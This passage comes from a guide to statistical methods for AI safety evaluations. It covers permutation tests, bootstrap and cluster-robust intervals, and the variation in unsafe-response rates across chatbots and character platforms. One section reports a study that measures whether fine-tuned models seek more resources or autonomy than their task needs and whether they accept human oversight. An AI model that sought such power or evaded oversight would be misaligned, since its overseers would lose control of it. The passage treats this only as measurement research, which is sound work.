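Every test so far compares its statistic with a standard curve or a complete list of equally likely outcomes, but some study designs offer neither. Suppose an evaluator tests 20 characters on one platform, and the worst gives unsafe answers 22 percentage points more often than the best. Twenty equally safe characters would also show some gap, and its likely size depends on how the evaluator assigned the questions. A computer can estimate that size by simulating the study thousands of times with identical characters. The results form a null distribution, which is the set of values the statistic takes when the groups do not differ.

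### The procedure

1. State the null hypothesis. For the 20 characters, it is that all of them have the same probability of answering any given question unsafely.
2. Choose a statistic, such as one character's rate, the standard deviation of all the rates, or the gap between the highest and the lowest.
3. Draw question sets the way the study did. If each character got its own random set, draw 20 sets. If they all got the same questions, use one set for everyone.
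4. Generate answers for identical characters and calculate the statistic, with the same scoring rules and exclusions as for the real data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times. The number of repetitions is B, often 10,000.
6. Count the exceedances, which are the simulated values at least as large as the real one, and report p = (1 + exceedances)/(1 + B).

The analyst should choose the statistic before seeing the rates, because different statistics detect different patterns. Suppose each of the 20 characters answers its own random set of 100 questions. If one character has a true rate of 80% and the other 19 have 60%, the largest gap is significant about 83% of the time and the standard deviation about 65%. If ten characters have a true rate of 55% and ten have 65%, the standard deviation is significant about 81% of the time and the largest gap about 55% (own arithmetic). A single character's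 rate is a suitable statistic only if the analyst named that character in advance, since the worst of 20 will look bad by luck alone.

### Twenty identical characters

Suppose all 20 characters have a true unsafe-response rate of 60%, and each answers its own random set of 100 questions. The standard deviation of the measured rates is then √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or 4.9 points. The highest and lowest of 20 roughly normal values are on average 3.7 standard deviations apart, so the expected gap between the best and worst character is about 18 points, even though all 20 have the same true rate.

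Now suppose all the characters get the same 100 questions. Every character has a 0.9 probability of an unsafe answer on the 50 hard questions and 0.3 on the 50 easy ones, so the average is still 60%. The variance of a single answer is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 on the hard questions and 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 on the easy ones, or 0.15 on average. The standard deviation of the rates is √(0.15/100), or 3.9 points, and the expected gap falls to about 14.5 points.

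The difference comes from which questions each character happens to get. With separate random sets, some characters get 55 hard questions and others 45, and this alone gives the rates a standard deviation of 3 points. Randomness in the answers alone gives 3.9 points. The variances add, so the combined standard deviation is about 4.9 points (3² + 3.9² ≈ 4.9²). When every character gets the same questions, only the 3.9 points from the answers remain.

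| | Separate random sets | Same questions for all |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the rates | 4.9 points | 3.9 points |
| Expected gap between best and worst | 18.3 points | 14.5 points |
| p-value for an observed gap of 22 points | 0.18 | 0.013 |

The simulation has to assign questions the way the study did. The observed gap of 22 points is significant if the characters all answered the same questions, but unremarkable if each had its own set. If the characters shared their questions but the simulation gives each its own set, the test will miss real differences. If they had separate sets but the simulation gives them all the same questions, a gap of 20 points looks significant, even though identical characters produce a gap that large about 35% of the time (own arithmetic).

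This also applies to designs in between, such as giving each character different questions but always 50 hard and 50 easy ones. In this example the standard deviation would again be 3.9 points, because every character gets the same mix. A simulation that drew 100 questions at random from the whole pool would give 4.9 points.

In practice, the analyst doesn't know the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, so they reuse the recorded answers instead. With separate random sets, the computer pools all 2,000 answers and reassigns them at random, 100 to each character. With shared questions, it shuffles the 20 answers to each question among the 20 characters, so that each character still has one answer to every question.

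### Why add 1?

If the null hypothesis is true, the real statistic is one more draw from the same distribution as the B simulated ones. Ignoring ties, each of the B + 1 values is equally likely to be the largest, so the real one is the largest with probability 1/(B + 1), which is the p-value the formula gives when no simulated value exceeds the real one. *Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) describes the same rule as including the original, unshuffled data among the shuffles. The rule is exact if all the shuffles are different. If some can repeat, the p-value comes out slightly too large, which makes false positives slightly less likely.

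Without the 1, the p-value is too small. With B = 100, an analyst who divides the number of exceedances by B would call a result significant at the 5% level if there were five or fewer. The real value then only has to rank in the top 6 of 101, which happens 5.9% of the time when nothing differs.

The error matters more when there are many tests. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many software packages leave out the 1, so they can feed a p-value of exactly zero into corrections for multiple testing. Comparing 16 platforms pair by pair takes 120 tests. A Bonferroni correction multiplies each p-value by 120, which leaves a zero unchanged. With B = 1,000, each pair of equally safe platforms has a 1 in 1,001 chance of a zero, so the chance of at least one false alarm is about 11% instead of 5% if the tests are independent (own arithmetic). With the 1 included, the smallest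 possible p-value is 1/1,001, or 0.12 after correction, so no pair can be significant unless the analyst runs at least 2,399 repetitions.

A simulated p-value also has random error, because another run would give a slightly different count. With B repetitions, its standard error is about √(p(1 − p)/B). For a p-value near 0.05, 1,000 repetitions typically give results between 0.036 and 0.064, and 10,000 give results between 0.046 and 0.054. When the result is close to the threshold, 1,000 repetitions are too few. Very small p-values have large relative errors because they are based on few exceedances. Hu and colleagues' 0.0003 came from about 15 exceedances in 50,000 shuffles, so its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.00015 to 0.00045 (own arithmetic).

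More repetitions reduce only this error and can't make up for a shortage of data. For example, if two models differ on only four questions, the two-sided p-value can't fall below 0.125.

### Do the characters on a platform differ?

Wei and colleagues needed a null distribution to tell whether some characters on each of their 16 platforms were less safe than others or whether the rates differed only because each character answered just 50 questions. They reasoned that, if all the characters on a platform were equally safe, the number of unsafe answers per character would follow a binomial distribution, as does the number of heads in 50 tosses of a biased coin.

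To check this, they randomly split a general-purpose model's answers to the 5,000 questions into 100 sets of 50, and treated each set as the answers of one artificial character. These characters were identical by construction, and their unsafe-response rates followed a binomial distribution. Wei and colleagues then used a chi-square goodness-of-fit test to compare the real characters' rates with a binomial distribution. Each cell in the test is a range of unsafe-response rates, and its count is the number of characters in that range. The p-value was below 0.001 on all 16 platforms.

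The binomial distribution fits here, even though some questions are much harder than others, because Wei and colleagues assigned the questions at random. Each question a character got was a random pick from the whole pool, so its chance of producing an unsafe answer was the platform's overall rate. Dividing up a fixed pool makes the variance of a character's rate at most 1% smaller than the binomial formula gives (own arithmetic). If all 100 characters had answered the same 50 questions, the binomial distribution would have been too wide, as in the 20-character example.

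The artificial characters confirm the shape of the distribution, but their spread is too narrow for the platforms. If identical characters are asked 50 questions each, the standard deviation of their rates is 5.4 points at the general models' average rate of 17.7%, and 6.7 points at the platforms' average of 65.1% (own arithmetic). An analyst who used the general models' spread as the null for a platform would too often mistake chance variation for real differences. Pooling a platform's own answers and dealing them out again in sets of 50 avoids this because it simulates the null at that platform's own rate.

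If 100 characters all had a true rate of 65.1%, luck alone would make the highest and lowest observed rates differ by about 34 points on average (own arithmetic). A platform whose characters range from 48% to 82% may therefore have no unusually safe or unsafe characters.

The simulation should also apply the scoring rules. Some platforms permit certain characters to produce adult content, and Wei and colleagues did not count those characters' unsafe answers to adult-content questions. On a platform that permits adult content for only some characters, the same answers can therefore get different scores. Wei and colleagues found that this rule made little difference to the platforms' overall rates, but it could lower a single character's rate by about 6 points, nearly one standard deviation, if 3 of its 50 questions were about adult content and it answered all three unsafely.

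The standard deviation of the rates measures how much the characters differ, once the analyst subtracts the part due to luck. Suppose 100 characters on a platform with a 65% unsafe-response rate have measured rates with a standard deviation of 10 points. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 6.7 points, so the true rates have a standard deviation of √(10² − 6.7²), or about 7.4 points. With this design, any measured standard deviation above about 7.5 points would be significant at the 0.05 level (own arithmetic).

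The comparisons by character type suggest that some of the real differences are large. Villains, members of criminal groups, sex workers and adult-content creators averaged more than 15 points above their platforms' overall rates, and child characters averaged 9.7 points below. Wei and colleagues point out that child characters are never permitted to produce adult content, and that characters with this restriction generally have lower rates.

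### Shuffling labels

A permutation test keeps all the recorded answers and randomly shuffles only their group labels. The test is valid if the labels are exchangeable under the null hypothesis, meaning that any reassignment was as likely as the actual assignment. The analyst has to decide which labels meet that condition.

When two models answer the same questions, their labels are exchangeable within each question, so the simulation swaps the two answers to each question independently with probability one half. If the scores are binary and the statistic is the difference in rates, this is the exact version of McNemar's test.

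Swapping also works for statistics that have no standard test. In the seven-question example of severity grades, model A's grades exceed model B's by 10 in total. Six questions have a nonzero difference, so there are 64 patterns of swaps, and 8 of them give a total difference of at least 10 in either direction. The p-value is 8/64, or 0.125, which happens to match the signed-rank test. The swap test uses the average grade directly, so it suits an analyst who is willing to treat the steps between grades as equal. The same method could also test the number of answers graded 5.

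With more than two models, the computer shuffles all the labels within each question. In HealthAdvice, the best and worst of the four chatbots were 21.6 points apart. Shuffling within questions simulates equally good chatbots and would give an average gap of about 5.5 points. Shuffling all 888 labels freely would give 6.4 points, because it ignores that every chatbot answered the same questions (own arithmetic). Luck doesn't explain a gap of 21.6 points under either method, but with a smaller gap the choice of method could decide the result.

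The shuffle should remove only the difference being tested. Suppose an analyst is testing whether a platform's popular characters are less safe than its randomly chosen ones. Shuffling individual answers would assume that all the characters are equally safe, which Wei and colleagues' results contradict. It would make the null distribution too narrow and produce false alarms. Shuffling the labels "popular" and "random" among characters, while keeping each character's answers together, preserves the differences between characters.

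### The bootstrap answers another question

The bootstrap also resamples questions, and analysts sometimes confuse it with a null simulation. The computer draws n questions with replacement from a benchmark of n questions, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It then recalculates the difference between the models on this set. After many repetitions, the middle 95% of the results form a confidence interval. The results are centred on the observed difference instead of zero because the bootstrap doesn't assume that the models are equally safe.

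| Method | What the computer redraws | Centre of the results | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null simulation | Question sets and answers for identical groups | What luck alone would give | p-value |
| Permutation | Group labels on the recorded answers | What luck alone would give | p-value |
| Bootstrap | Recorded questions, with replacement | The observed difference | Confidence interval |

Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, used the bootstrap to measure how fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) changes a model's behaviour. He trained copies of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful instead of correct. He asked each copy 30 questions, with six paraphrases of each, about whether it would seek more resources or autonomy than its task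 needed. The copy trained only on harmful answers gave the acceptable response 12.1 points less often than the one trained only on correct answers, with a 95% interval from 7.9 to 16.5. For a copy trained on 75% harmful answers, the fall was 1.2 points, with an interval from a fall of 3.2 to a rise of 1.4. Each of the 10,000 resamples drew whole questions with all their paraphrases, because a model's answers to paraphrases of the same question tend to be similar.

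The first interval excludes zero, so the difference is significant at the 0.05 level. The proportion of resampled differences that are at least 12.1 points is not a valid p-value. The resamples centre on the observed difference, so about half of them would be at least that large whatever its size.

The bootstrap also fails for the largest gap among many groups, so the analyst needs a null simulation for it. With the 20 identical characters that have separate question sets, chance alone gives the measured rates a standard deviation of 4.9 points. Resampling each character's questions adds the same amount of chance variation again, which raises the standard deviation to 6.9 points and the average largest gap to about 26 points (own arithmetic). The true gap is zero, but an interval built from these resamples would almost never include zero.

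### Comparing a model with itself

A simulation or a formula can leave out a source of noise that nobody thought of. An evaluator can check for this by comparing a model with itself, since any significant difference would then be a false alarm.

Kaplan built this check into his study by asking every model every question twice. He tested 40 configurations of two open models, with different training data and settings, on three sets of questions. A configuration's two runs typically differed by about 3 points on the questions about seeking resources. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero for 2 of the 40 configurations on those questions, 1 on questions about accepting human oversight, and none on harmful requests.

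That makes 3 false alarms in 120 comparisons, compared with the 6 expected at a 5% rate. A correct method would produce 3 or fewer about 14% of the time, so the result is consistent with a correct method. Forty comparisons are a coarse check, though, because a faulty method with a 10% false-alarm rate would still produce 2 or fewer about 22% of the time (own arithmetic).

A comparison of two runs measures only the effects of what varied between them. Kaplan's runs used the same questions, so they capture variation in the answers and any inconsistency in the model that labelled them, but not how the result would change with new questions. They also missed variation between rented servers, which changed the unmodified Qwen model's rate by up to about 3 points. Some of his comparisons between training mixtures involved different servers, and he warns against reading anything into differences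 of that size. The self-comparison has to copy the conditions of the real comparison, including any difference in servers, just as a null simulation has to copy the assignment of questions.

In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) test whether changing a prompt alters a model's answers. They collect k answers to the original prompt and k to the changed one. Another program converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so that any two answers can be scored for similarity. The test statistic is the distance between two sets of similarity scores. The first set comes from comparing the original answers with each other, which shows the model's ordinary variation, and the second from comparing the original answers with the answers to the changed prompt.

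They pool the 2k answers, split them at random into two groups of k and recalculate the distance. They repeat this B times and calculate the p-value as (1 + exceedances)/(1 + B). Collecting fresh answers for every repetition would also work, but it would require far more sampling. They shuffle the answers rather than the similarity scores because each answer contributes to many scores, so the scores are not independent.

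The distance alone is hard to interpret. In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues added an instruction such as "Act as a doctor" or "Act as a comedian" to a healthcare question. The child persona's distance of 0.27 for GPT-4 was not significant, but the robot persona's slightly smaller distance of 0.26 for GPT-3.5 was significant. When a model's answers vary more from run to run, the distance must be larger to be significant.

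The result also depends on the program that measures similarity. For one model, three of eight personas were significant with Rauba and colleagues' main program, and all eight were with each of three alternatives. The shuffling is valid with any of these programs, but they are sensitive to different features of the text, and none measures safety. A persona could change the wording of every answer without changing the unsafe-response rate, so a safety evaluator would replace the distance with that rate. The test also covers one prompt at a time, so a significant result is not evidence about other prompts.

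Rauba and colleagues also tried changes to patient records that should not affect medical advice, such as a different name, and changes that should, such as a different cholesterol level. They report on their conference poster that, at a threshold that flagged 5% of the irrelevant changes, the test flagged 23% of the relevant ones for Mistral-7B, the best of the eight models, and 2% for Gemma-2-9B. A relevant change can go unflagged because the test is weak or because the model ignored the change, and these figures do not separate the two causes. Changing a name is also a less reliable check than rerunning the same prompt, because a model may really treat two names differently, in which case flagging the change would be correct.

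## What if the answers are not independent?

Kaplan's bootstrap kept each question's paraphrases together because a model tends to answer them alike. Answers form a cluster when they are similar because they share a question, template, persona or model. Chi-square and Mann-Whitney tests assume independent observations, so clusters can make their p-values too small and produce too many false positives.

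### What ties answers together

Answers from repeated runs of one prompt are usually the most strongly correlated. A model that refuses a request once will probably refuse it again, so the second answer adds little information. Answers to paraphrases and to questions built from one template are also correlated, because a model that fails on one version is likely to fail on another.

Conversations with the same simulated user are also related. In MIRROR-Eval, the companion-app benchmark, Liao and colleagues found that companion configurations averaged 29.2 harmful flags per conversation with an elderly widow who had a suicide plan, compared with 8.9 with a 26-year-old woman at the same stage.

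Models from one developer may share training data and safety rules. *Validation Bias in Large Language Model Responses to Cancer Treatment Queries* covers 14 models from only six developers, and six of the models are Google's. Models from the same developer can still behave differently. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash gave unsafe responses in 0.8% of conversations, and its Gemma 3 4B did so in 35.6%.

### The design effect

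The design effect is the factor by which clustering inflates the variance of a measured rate. For clusters of m answers each, it is

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the correlation between two answers from the same cluster. If ρ is 0, answers in a cluster are no more alike than any others. If ρ is 1, they are all identical.

The design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, comes from the variance of the sum of the m answers in a cluster. If each answer has variance σ², the sum of m independent answers has variance mσ². Correlation adds a covariance of ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance becomes mσ² × (1 + (m − 1)ρ). Dividing the number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent answers that would give an equally precise estimate.

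For example, in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama with 30 suicide-related prompts in March 2026. They submitted each prompt to each chatbot 100 times through its public website and 100 times through its application programming interface (API), the channel that software developers use. A classifier labelled an answer as direct if it gave specific information or guidance. A direct answer is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be the right response to someone asking for help with suicidal thoughts.

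Each chatbot gave 3,000 answers through each channel. If ρ were 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5, and the 3,000 answers would carry as much information as about 59 independent ones.

The published counts show that the real correlation is higher. Through the API, ChatGPT answered directly 66.7% of the time, so the variance of a single answer is 0.667 × 0.333, or 0.222. The variance within a prompt, averaged over the 30 prompts, is only 0.025. The other 0.197 comes from differences between prompts, so ρ is about 0.197/0.222, or 0.89. The design effect is then about 89, and the effective sample size is about 34 (own arithmetic).

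Running each of the 30 prompts once would have given 30 answers. The other 2,970 answers added only about as much information as four more prompts would have.

### How often do refusals change between runs?

Repeated runs add little information when a model nearly always makes the same decision. In Cantor and colleagues' data, all 100 answers got the same label in 222 of the 300 combinations of prompt, chatbot and channel (own count).

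*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters on 876 harmful prompts. Each model answered each prompt 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures, and a judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Across all 20 runs, the label changed at least once for 18% to 28% of prompts, depending on the model. Across the five runs at a single temperature, it changed for 5% to 12% of prompts at temperature 0 and for 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

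The changes were concentrated in certain topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen called a prompt unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 answers had the same label. By that standard, 89% of the 112 copyright prompts were unstable, compared with none of the 15 self-harm prompts. Some of the changes may also come from the judge. At least one change occurred in 32% of Llama's prompts with one judge model and 27% with another.

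Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt, because a single answer can misrepresent the model's usual response. This helps classify individual prompts but adds little to the estimate of the overall rate. If answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.89, three runs per prompt give only 8% more information about the rate than one (own arithmetic). Spending the same number of runs on new prompts would improve the estimate more.

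### Would clustering change the MIRROR-Eval results?

Treating MIRROR-Eval's 10 conversations for each combination of platform configuration, persona and crisis stage as a cluster gives a design effect of 1 + 9ρ. A chi-square statistic is a squared gap divided by its variance, so dividing the published statistic by the design effect roughly adjusts it for clustering. With 1 degree of freedom, the adjusted statistic must exceed 3.84 to be significant at the 5% level. The table shows the adjusted values (own arithmetic).

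| Companion apps compared with | Published χ² | If ρ = 0.1 | If ρ = 0.5 | If ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 15.72 | 8.27 | 2.86 | 1.57 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.16 | 39.56 | 13.67 | 7.52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 214.66 | 112.98 | 39.03 | 21.47 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 223.11 | 117.43 | 40.57 | 22.31 |

The Grok comparison, which uses the share of conversations with at least one flag, stops being significant once ρ exceeds about 0.34. The other three would remain significant even if all 10 conversations in a set always had the same outcome. The p-value for GPT-5.5 would then be about 0.000004.

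This is a sensitivity check, not a corrected result. It may be too strict because every platform faced the same personas, so differences between personas partly cancel out, as in any paired comparison. For example, the widow with a plan drew the most flags at that stage from both companion apps and general models.

It may also be too lenient, because the real clusters could be larger. If conversations with the same persona are alike across both crisis stages, each cluster has 20 conversations, and the Grok result loses significance at a ρ of about 0.16 (own arithmetic).

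### One value per cluster

The simplest remedy is to reduce each cluster to a single number and test those numbers. For repeated runs, for example, Miller recommends averaging the answers to each question, then calculating the standard error across questions.

The 30 prompt averages give ChatGPT's rate of direct answers through the API a standard error of 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.9 if the 3,000 answers were independent. The 95% interval therefore runs from about 50% to 84%, instead of 65% to 68% (own arithmetic).

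To compare the two channels, the analyst subtracts the website rate from the API rate for each prompt. The analyst divides the average of the 30 gaps by its standard error and compares the result with the t distribution, which is slightly wider than the normal curve to allow for the small sample. The table shows the results for all five chatbots (own arithmetic).

| Chatbot | Direct, API | Direct, website | Gap in points | Standard error | p-value |
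|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 66.7% | 62.5% | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.26 |
| Claude | 87.5% | 68.8% | 18.7 | 7.0 | 0.012 |
| Gemini | 71.0% | 76.7% | −5.7 | 3.7 | 0.14 |
| Grok | 81.7% | 47.3% | 34.5 | 7.9 | below 0.001 |
| Llama | 80.0% | 55.5% | 24.5 | 7.0 | 0.001 |

A chi-square test on ChatGPT's 6,000 pooled answers would have given a p-value of 0.0007. But ChatGPT was more direct through the API on 7 prompts, less direct on 8, and no different on the other 15. One high-risk question, on which the rate was 100% through the API and 18% on the website, accounts for nearly two-thirds of the net gap. Another 30 prompts could easily reverse the result.

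Collapsing each cluster to a single value works with few clusters, provided the analyst uses the t distribution. The 95% interval then extends 2.05 standard errors either side of the estimate with 30 clusters, 2.57 with 6 and 4.30 with 3. The main drawback of collapsing is that a simple average of the cluster values gives a cluster of 2 answers the same weight as one of 200. Collapsing also makes it hard to adjust for features that vary within a cluster.

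### Clustered standard errors

Clustered standard errors keep the individual answers but allow those in the same cluster to be correlated. Miller brought this method from the social sciences to language-model evaluations in 2024. For n answers, the calculation is:

1. Subtract the overall rate from each score.
2. Add up these deviations within each cluster.
3. Square each cluster's total and add up the squares.
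4. Take the square root and divide by n.

Suppose a benchmark has four templates with three questions each, and a model answers every question from two templates unsafely and the rest safely. The overall rate is 50%, so the deviations from it total 1.5 in each unsafe cluster and −1.5 in each safe one. The squares of these four totals add up to 9, so the clustered standard error is √9/12, or 25 percentage points. The ordinary formula gives 14 points. If the failures were unrelated to the templates, positive and negative deviations would tend to cancel within each cluster, and the two standard errors would be similar.

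Miller calculated both clustered and ordinary standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. The clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, and 1.88 times on MGSM, which translates the same maths questions into several languages. On the reading test RACE-H, it was only 1.10 times the ordinary one. A safety benchmark that translates its prompts has the same structure as MGSM, so confidence intervals based on its ordinary standard errors may be much too narrow.

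To compare two models on the same questions, the analyst runs the same four steps on the question-by-question differences. This accounts for both pairing and clustering.

Clustered standard errors are too small when there are few clusters. They are calculated from the clusters' deviations from the overall rate. That rate is estimated from the same data, so it lies closer to the sampled clusters than the true rate does, which makes the deviations too small. With C equal-sized clusters, the estimated variance is on average (C − 1)/C of the correct value. The shortfall is 3% for 30 clusters but 50% for two. The usual multiplier of 1.96 also does not account for the unreliability of a variance estimated from a few clusters.

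### The cluster bootstrap

A cluster bootstrap resamples whole clusters instead of single questions and keeps all the answers in each cluster it draws. When two models answered the same questions, each resample must use the same clusters for both.

*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a free Python library with a function for this, `cluster_ci`, which resamples whole clusters. The input is a table with one row per scored answer, and one of its columns numbers repeated answers to the same question. Other functions calculate ordinary intervals, compare pairs of models, correct for many comparisons and estimate the number of questions needed. Chandrahas checked the library's bootstrap intervals on 200 simulated datasets and most of its other methods against established software. The library doesn't include estimating equations or mixed models, the two regression methods described below.

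Software can't make up for a shortage of clusters. With two clusters, a resample can contain only the first one twice, the second one twice or one of each. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how often 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true score on a coding benchmark. Each interval used 40 tasks from one or more software repositories, which were the clusters.

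| Repositories | Tasks from each | Intervals containing the true score |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5 | 91% |
| 4 | 10 | 82% |
| 2 | 20 | 53% |
| 1 | 40 | 0% |

With a single repository, every resample is identical, so the interval has no width. Even 10 clusters can be too few. On a maths benchmark with 10 templates and 10 questions from each, the intervals contained the true score 85% of the time.

One correction that helps, called CR2, enlarges the deviations to offset the bias described above. Another, the wild cluster bootstrap, keeps every cluster but randomly flips the signs of the deviations, with all those in a cluster flipping together. Qiu points out that these methods still rely on the clusters in the sample. If those clusters happen to be alike, no correction can recover the variation among the ones left out.

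### Generalised estimating equations

Generalised estimating equations (GEE) extend clustered standard errors to regression, so an analyst can adjust for other features. The analyst writes the log-odds of an unsafe answer as a sum of effects, such as those of question wording and conversation format, and chooses a provisional pattern of correlation within clusters. The common "exchangeable" pattern gives every pair of answers in a cluster the same correlation. The software estimates the effects and the correlation in turn until both settle. It then calculates standard errors from the actual cluster totals, so with many clusters they remain valid even if the provisional pattern is wrong.

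The cancer-query study used GEE to check its main result. The study tested 14 models on questions about 30 cancer treatments, half of them proven and half alternative. The simulated user's beliefs matched the medical evidence in some conversations and contradicted it in others, for example by promoting an unproven therapy. The unsafe-response rate was 5.1% when the beliefs matched the evidence and 14.4% when they contradicted it.

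An analysis that treated the 1,272 conversations as independent gave an odds ratio of 3.14, with a 95% interval from 2.07 to 4.78. GEE, with each model as a cluster, gave a similar odds ratio of 3.04 (p = 0.009), but its interval was wider, from 1.32 to 7.01. On the log scale, the right scale for odds ratios, the GEE interval is twice as wide, so accounting for clustering multiplied the estimated variance by about four (own arithmetic).

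A fourfold increase is modest for clusters that average 91 conversations. Every model received both kinds of question, so a model that is unsafe in general raises both rates. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences in how the models reacted to contradictory beliefs. Three of the 14 models (Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B and DeepSeek R1 Distill) gave 76 of the 125 unsafe responses, and the three safest gave one each (own arithmetic). Clustering would affect a comparison between commercial and open models far more, because each model belongs to only one group.

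Fourteen clusters are few for GEE, so even the wider interval is probably too narrow. Using a t distribution with 13 degrees of freedom instead of a normal distribution raises the p-value from 0.009 to about 0.02 (own arithmetic), which is still statistically significant. Treating the six developers as the clusters would leave too few for GEE to be reliable. The analysis also doesn't account for similarity between conversations about the same treatment.

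### Mixed models

A mixed model gives each cluster its own baseline. Cantor and colleagues used one in which the log-odds of a direct answer are the sum of effects for the chatbot, the channel and the prompt's risk level, plus a random intercept for each prompt. The random intercept reflects how much more or less likely the prompt is to get a direct answer than its risk level would suggest. In the model, these intercepts follow a normal distribution whose spread is estimated from the data.

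An odds ratio from a mixed model can differ greatly from one calculated from pooled rates. Cantor and colleagues report an odds ratio of 0.09 for the websites compared with the APIs, but the pooled rates of 62.2% and 77.4% give 0.48 (own arithmetic). The mixed model compares the two channels for the same prompt and chatbot, while the pooled figure averages over all prompts and chatbots. Many prompts drew almost only direct answers or almost none on either channel, which pulls the pooled odds ratio towards 1. GEE also estimates an average effect across clusters, so its odds ratios are usually closer to 1 than those from a mixed model.

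A random intercept also doesn't account for every kind of clustering. It allows some prompts to draw more direct answers than others, but it assumes that switching channel changes the odds by the same factor on every prompt. But using the API raised ChatGPT's rate of direct answers by 82 points on one prompt and lowered it by 24 points on two others. By ignoring such differences, a random-intercept model greatly overstates the evidence from the 100 runs of each prompt.

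Cantor and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for the difference between channels for all five chatbots, while the prompt-by-prompt comparison gives 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.14 for Gemini. The published p-values are reasonable evidence about these 30 prompts. To support a claim about suicide-related prompts in general, the statistical model would also need a random slope, which lets the channel's effect vary from prompt to prompt. The finding that Gemini is more direct on its website than through its API may not hold for other prompts.

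In the same analysis, the 95% interval for the channel's odds ratio runs from 0.08 to 0.10, but the interval for low-risk compared with very-low-risk prompts runs from 0.08 to 170. The second interval is so wide because there are only five prompts in one group and four in the other, and nearly all of them drew direct answers every time. More runs would hardly narrow it, because its precision depends on the number of prompts. With few clusters, a mixed model also has little data for estimating the spread of the random effects, so its intervals depend heavily on the assumption that those effects follow a normal curve.

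### Planning the number of clusters

An evaluator can avoid much of this trouble by spreading the questions over more sources. Qiu tested how well the design effect predicts the benefit. In his maths benchmark, each template produces many versions of one problem with different names and numbers. The standard deviation of the score across draws of problems was 2.7 points with 100 problems from 100 templates, and 9.2 points with 10 problems from each of 10 templates.

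Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 from a pilot of 15 source questions, then checked the resulting prediction on templates derived from other questions. The simple formula predicted that concentrating the problems on 10 templates would multiply the standard deviation by √(1 + 9 × 0.74), or 2.8, but the measured figure was 3.52. The formula assumes an unlimited supply of templates, whereas the comparison set of 100 used a large share of those available, so its score varied less than the formula assumed. A formula that accounted for the limited supply predicted 3.49.

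The correlation can be far lower for other kinds of cluster, such as coding tasks from the same repository, where Qiu's estimate was 0.037. Large clusters still matter at that level, because 40 tasks from two repositories were only as informative as about 26 chosen at random. An evaluator who already has question-by-question results from earlier models can use them to estimate ρ without collecting new data. On the coding benchmark, results from three earlier systems were enough for a good prediction for a typical new one.

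Some groupings do not create clustering. Qiu grouped another set of maths problems by subject and difficulty and estimated ρ at 0.40, but ordinary intervals were wide enough when every draw contained the same mix of subjects and difficulties. The same should apply to harm categories. If a benchmark always has 50 fraud questions and 50 self-harm questions, the difference between the categories should add no uncertainty to the overall rate.

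Qiu recommends widening the ordinary interval after the evaluation by a factor of √(1 + (m − 1)ρ), with ρ taken from the pilot. For average scores on the concentrated designs, the widened intervals contained the true value 93% to 98% of the time. They contained it less often when a problem counted as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeded, and only 76% of the time with 10 templates. Safety evaluators use a similar score when they count a question as failed if any of several attempts is unsafe, so the correction may not work for that score. Qiu tested only maths and coding, and a safety evaluator would need to estimate ρ from safety data.

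At a correlation of 0.74, doubling the number of problems per template from 5 to 10 reduces the standard deviation by only about 2%. Doubling the number of templates would reduce it by about 29% (own arithmetic).

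## What can a small benchmark or a rare failure show?

Clustering reduces the effective number of questions, and many safety benchmarks already have few. A benchmark of 500 questions in ten harm categories has only about 50 per category. If a model answers all 50 fraud questions safely, its true unsafe-response rate on such questions may still be well above zero. A model with a true rate of 5% would answer all 50 safely about 8% of the time.

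### Intervals near zero

If a model gives no unsafe answers, its measured unsafe-response rate p is 0, and so is the standard error, √(p(1−p)/n), where n is the number of answers. The standard 95% interval then runs from 0% to 0%, whether the model answered 10 questions or 10,000. With 1 unsafe answer out of 20, the interval runs from −4.6% to 14.6%, even though a rate can't be negative.

The formula fails because it uses the measured rate to estimate its own uncertainty. The Wilson interval instead checks every possible true rate θ and keeps those for which the measured rate is within 1.96 standard errors, calculating the standard error from θ:

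|p − θ| ≤ 1.96 × √(θ(1−θ)/n).

If the true rate were 3.7%, the standard error on 100 questions would be 1.89 points, and 1.96 × 1.89 is 3.7. A result of 0 out of 100 is therefore just compatible with a true rate of 3.7%, which is the upper limit. Solving for θ in general gives

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

with z = 1.96. When there are no unsafe answers, the upper limit is simply 3.84/(n + 3.84).

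The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the normal curve. Its upper limit is the true rate θ at which the observed count or a lower one would have a 2.5% chance of occurring. For 0 out of 100, solving (1 − θ)¹⁰⁰ = 0.025 gives 3.6%. The interval contains the true rate at least 95% of the time, but it is usually wider than necessary.

A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a distribution describing which rates were plausible before the test. If every rate from 0 to 1 was equally plausible, then after k unsafe answers to n questions the updated distribution is Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k), and the interval covers its middle 95%. Given that prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside the interval, an interpretation the other intervals don't have.

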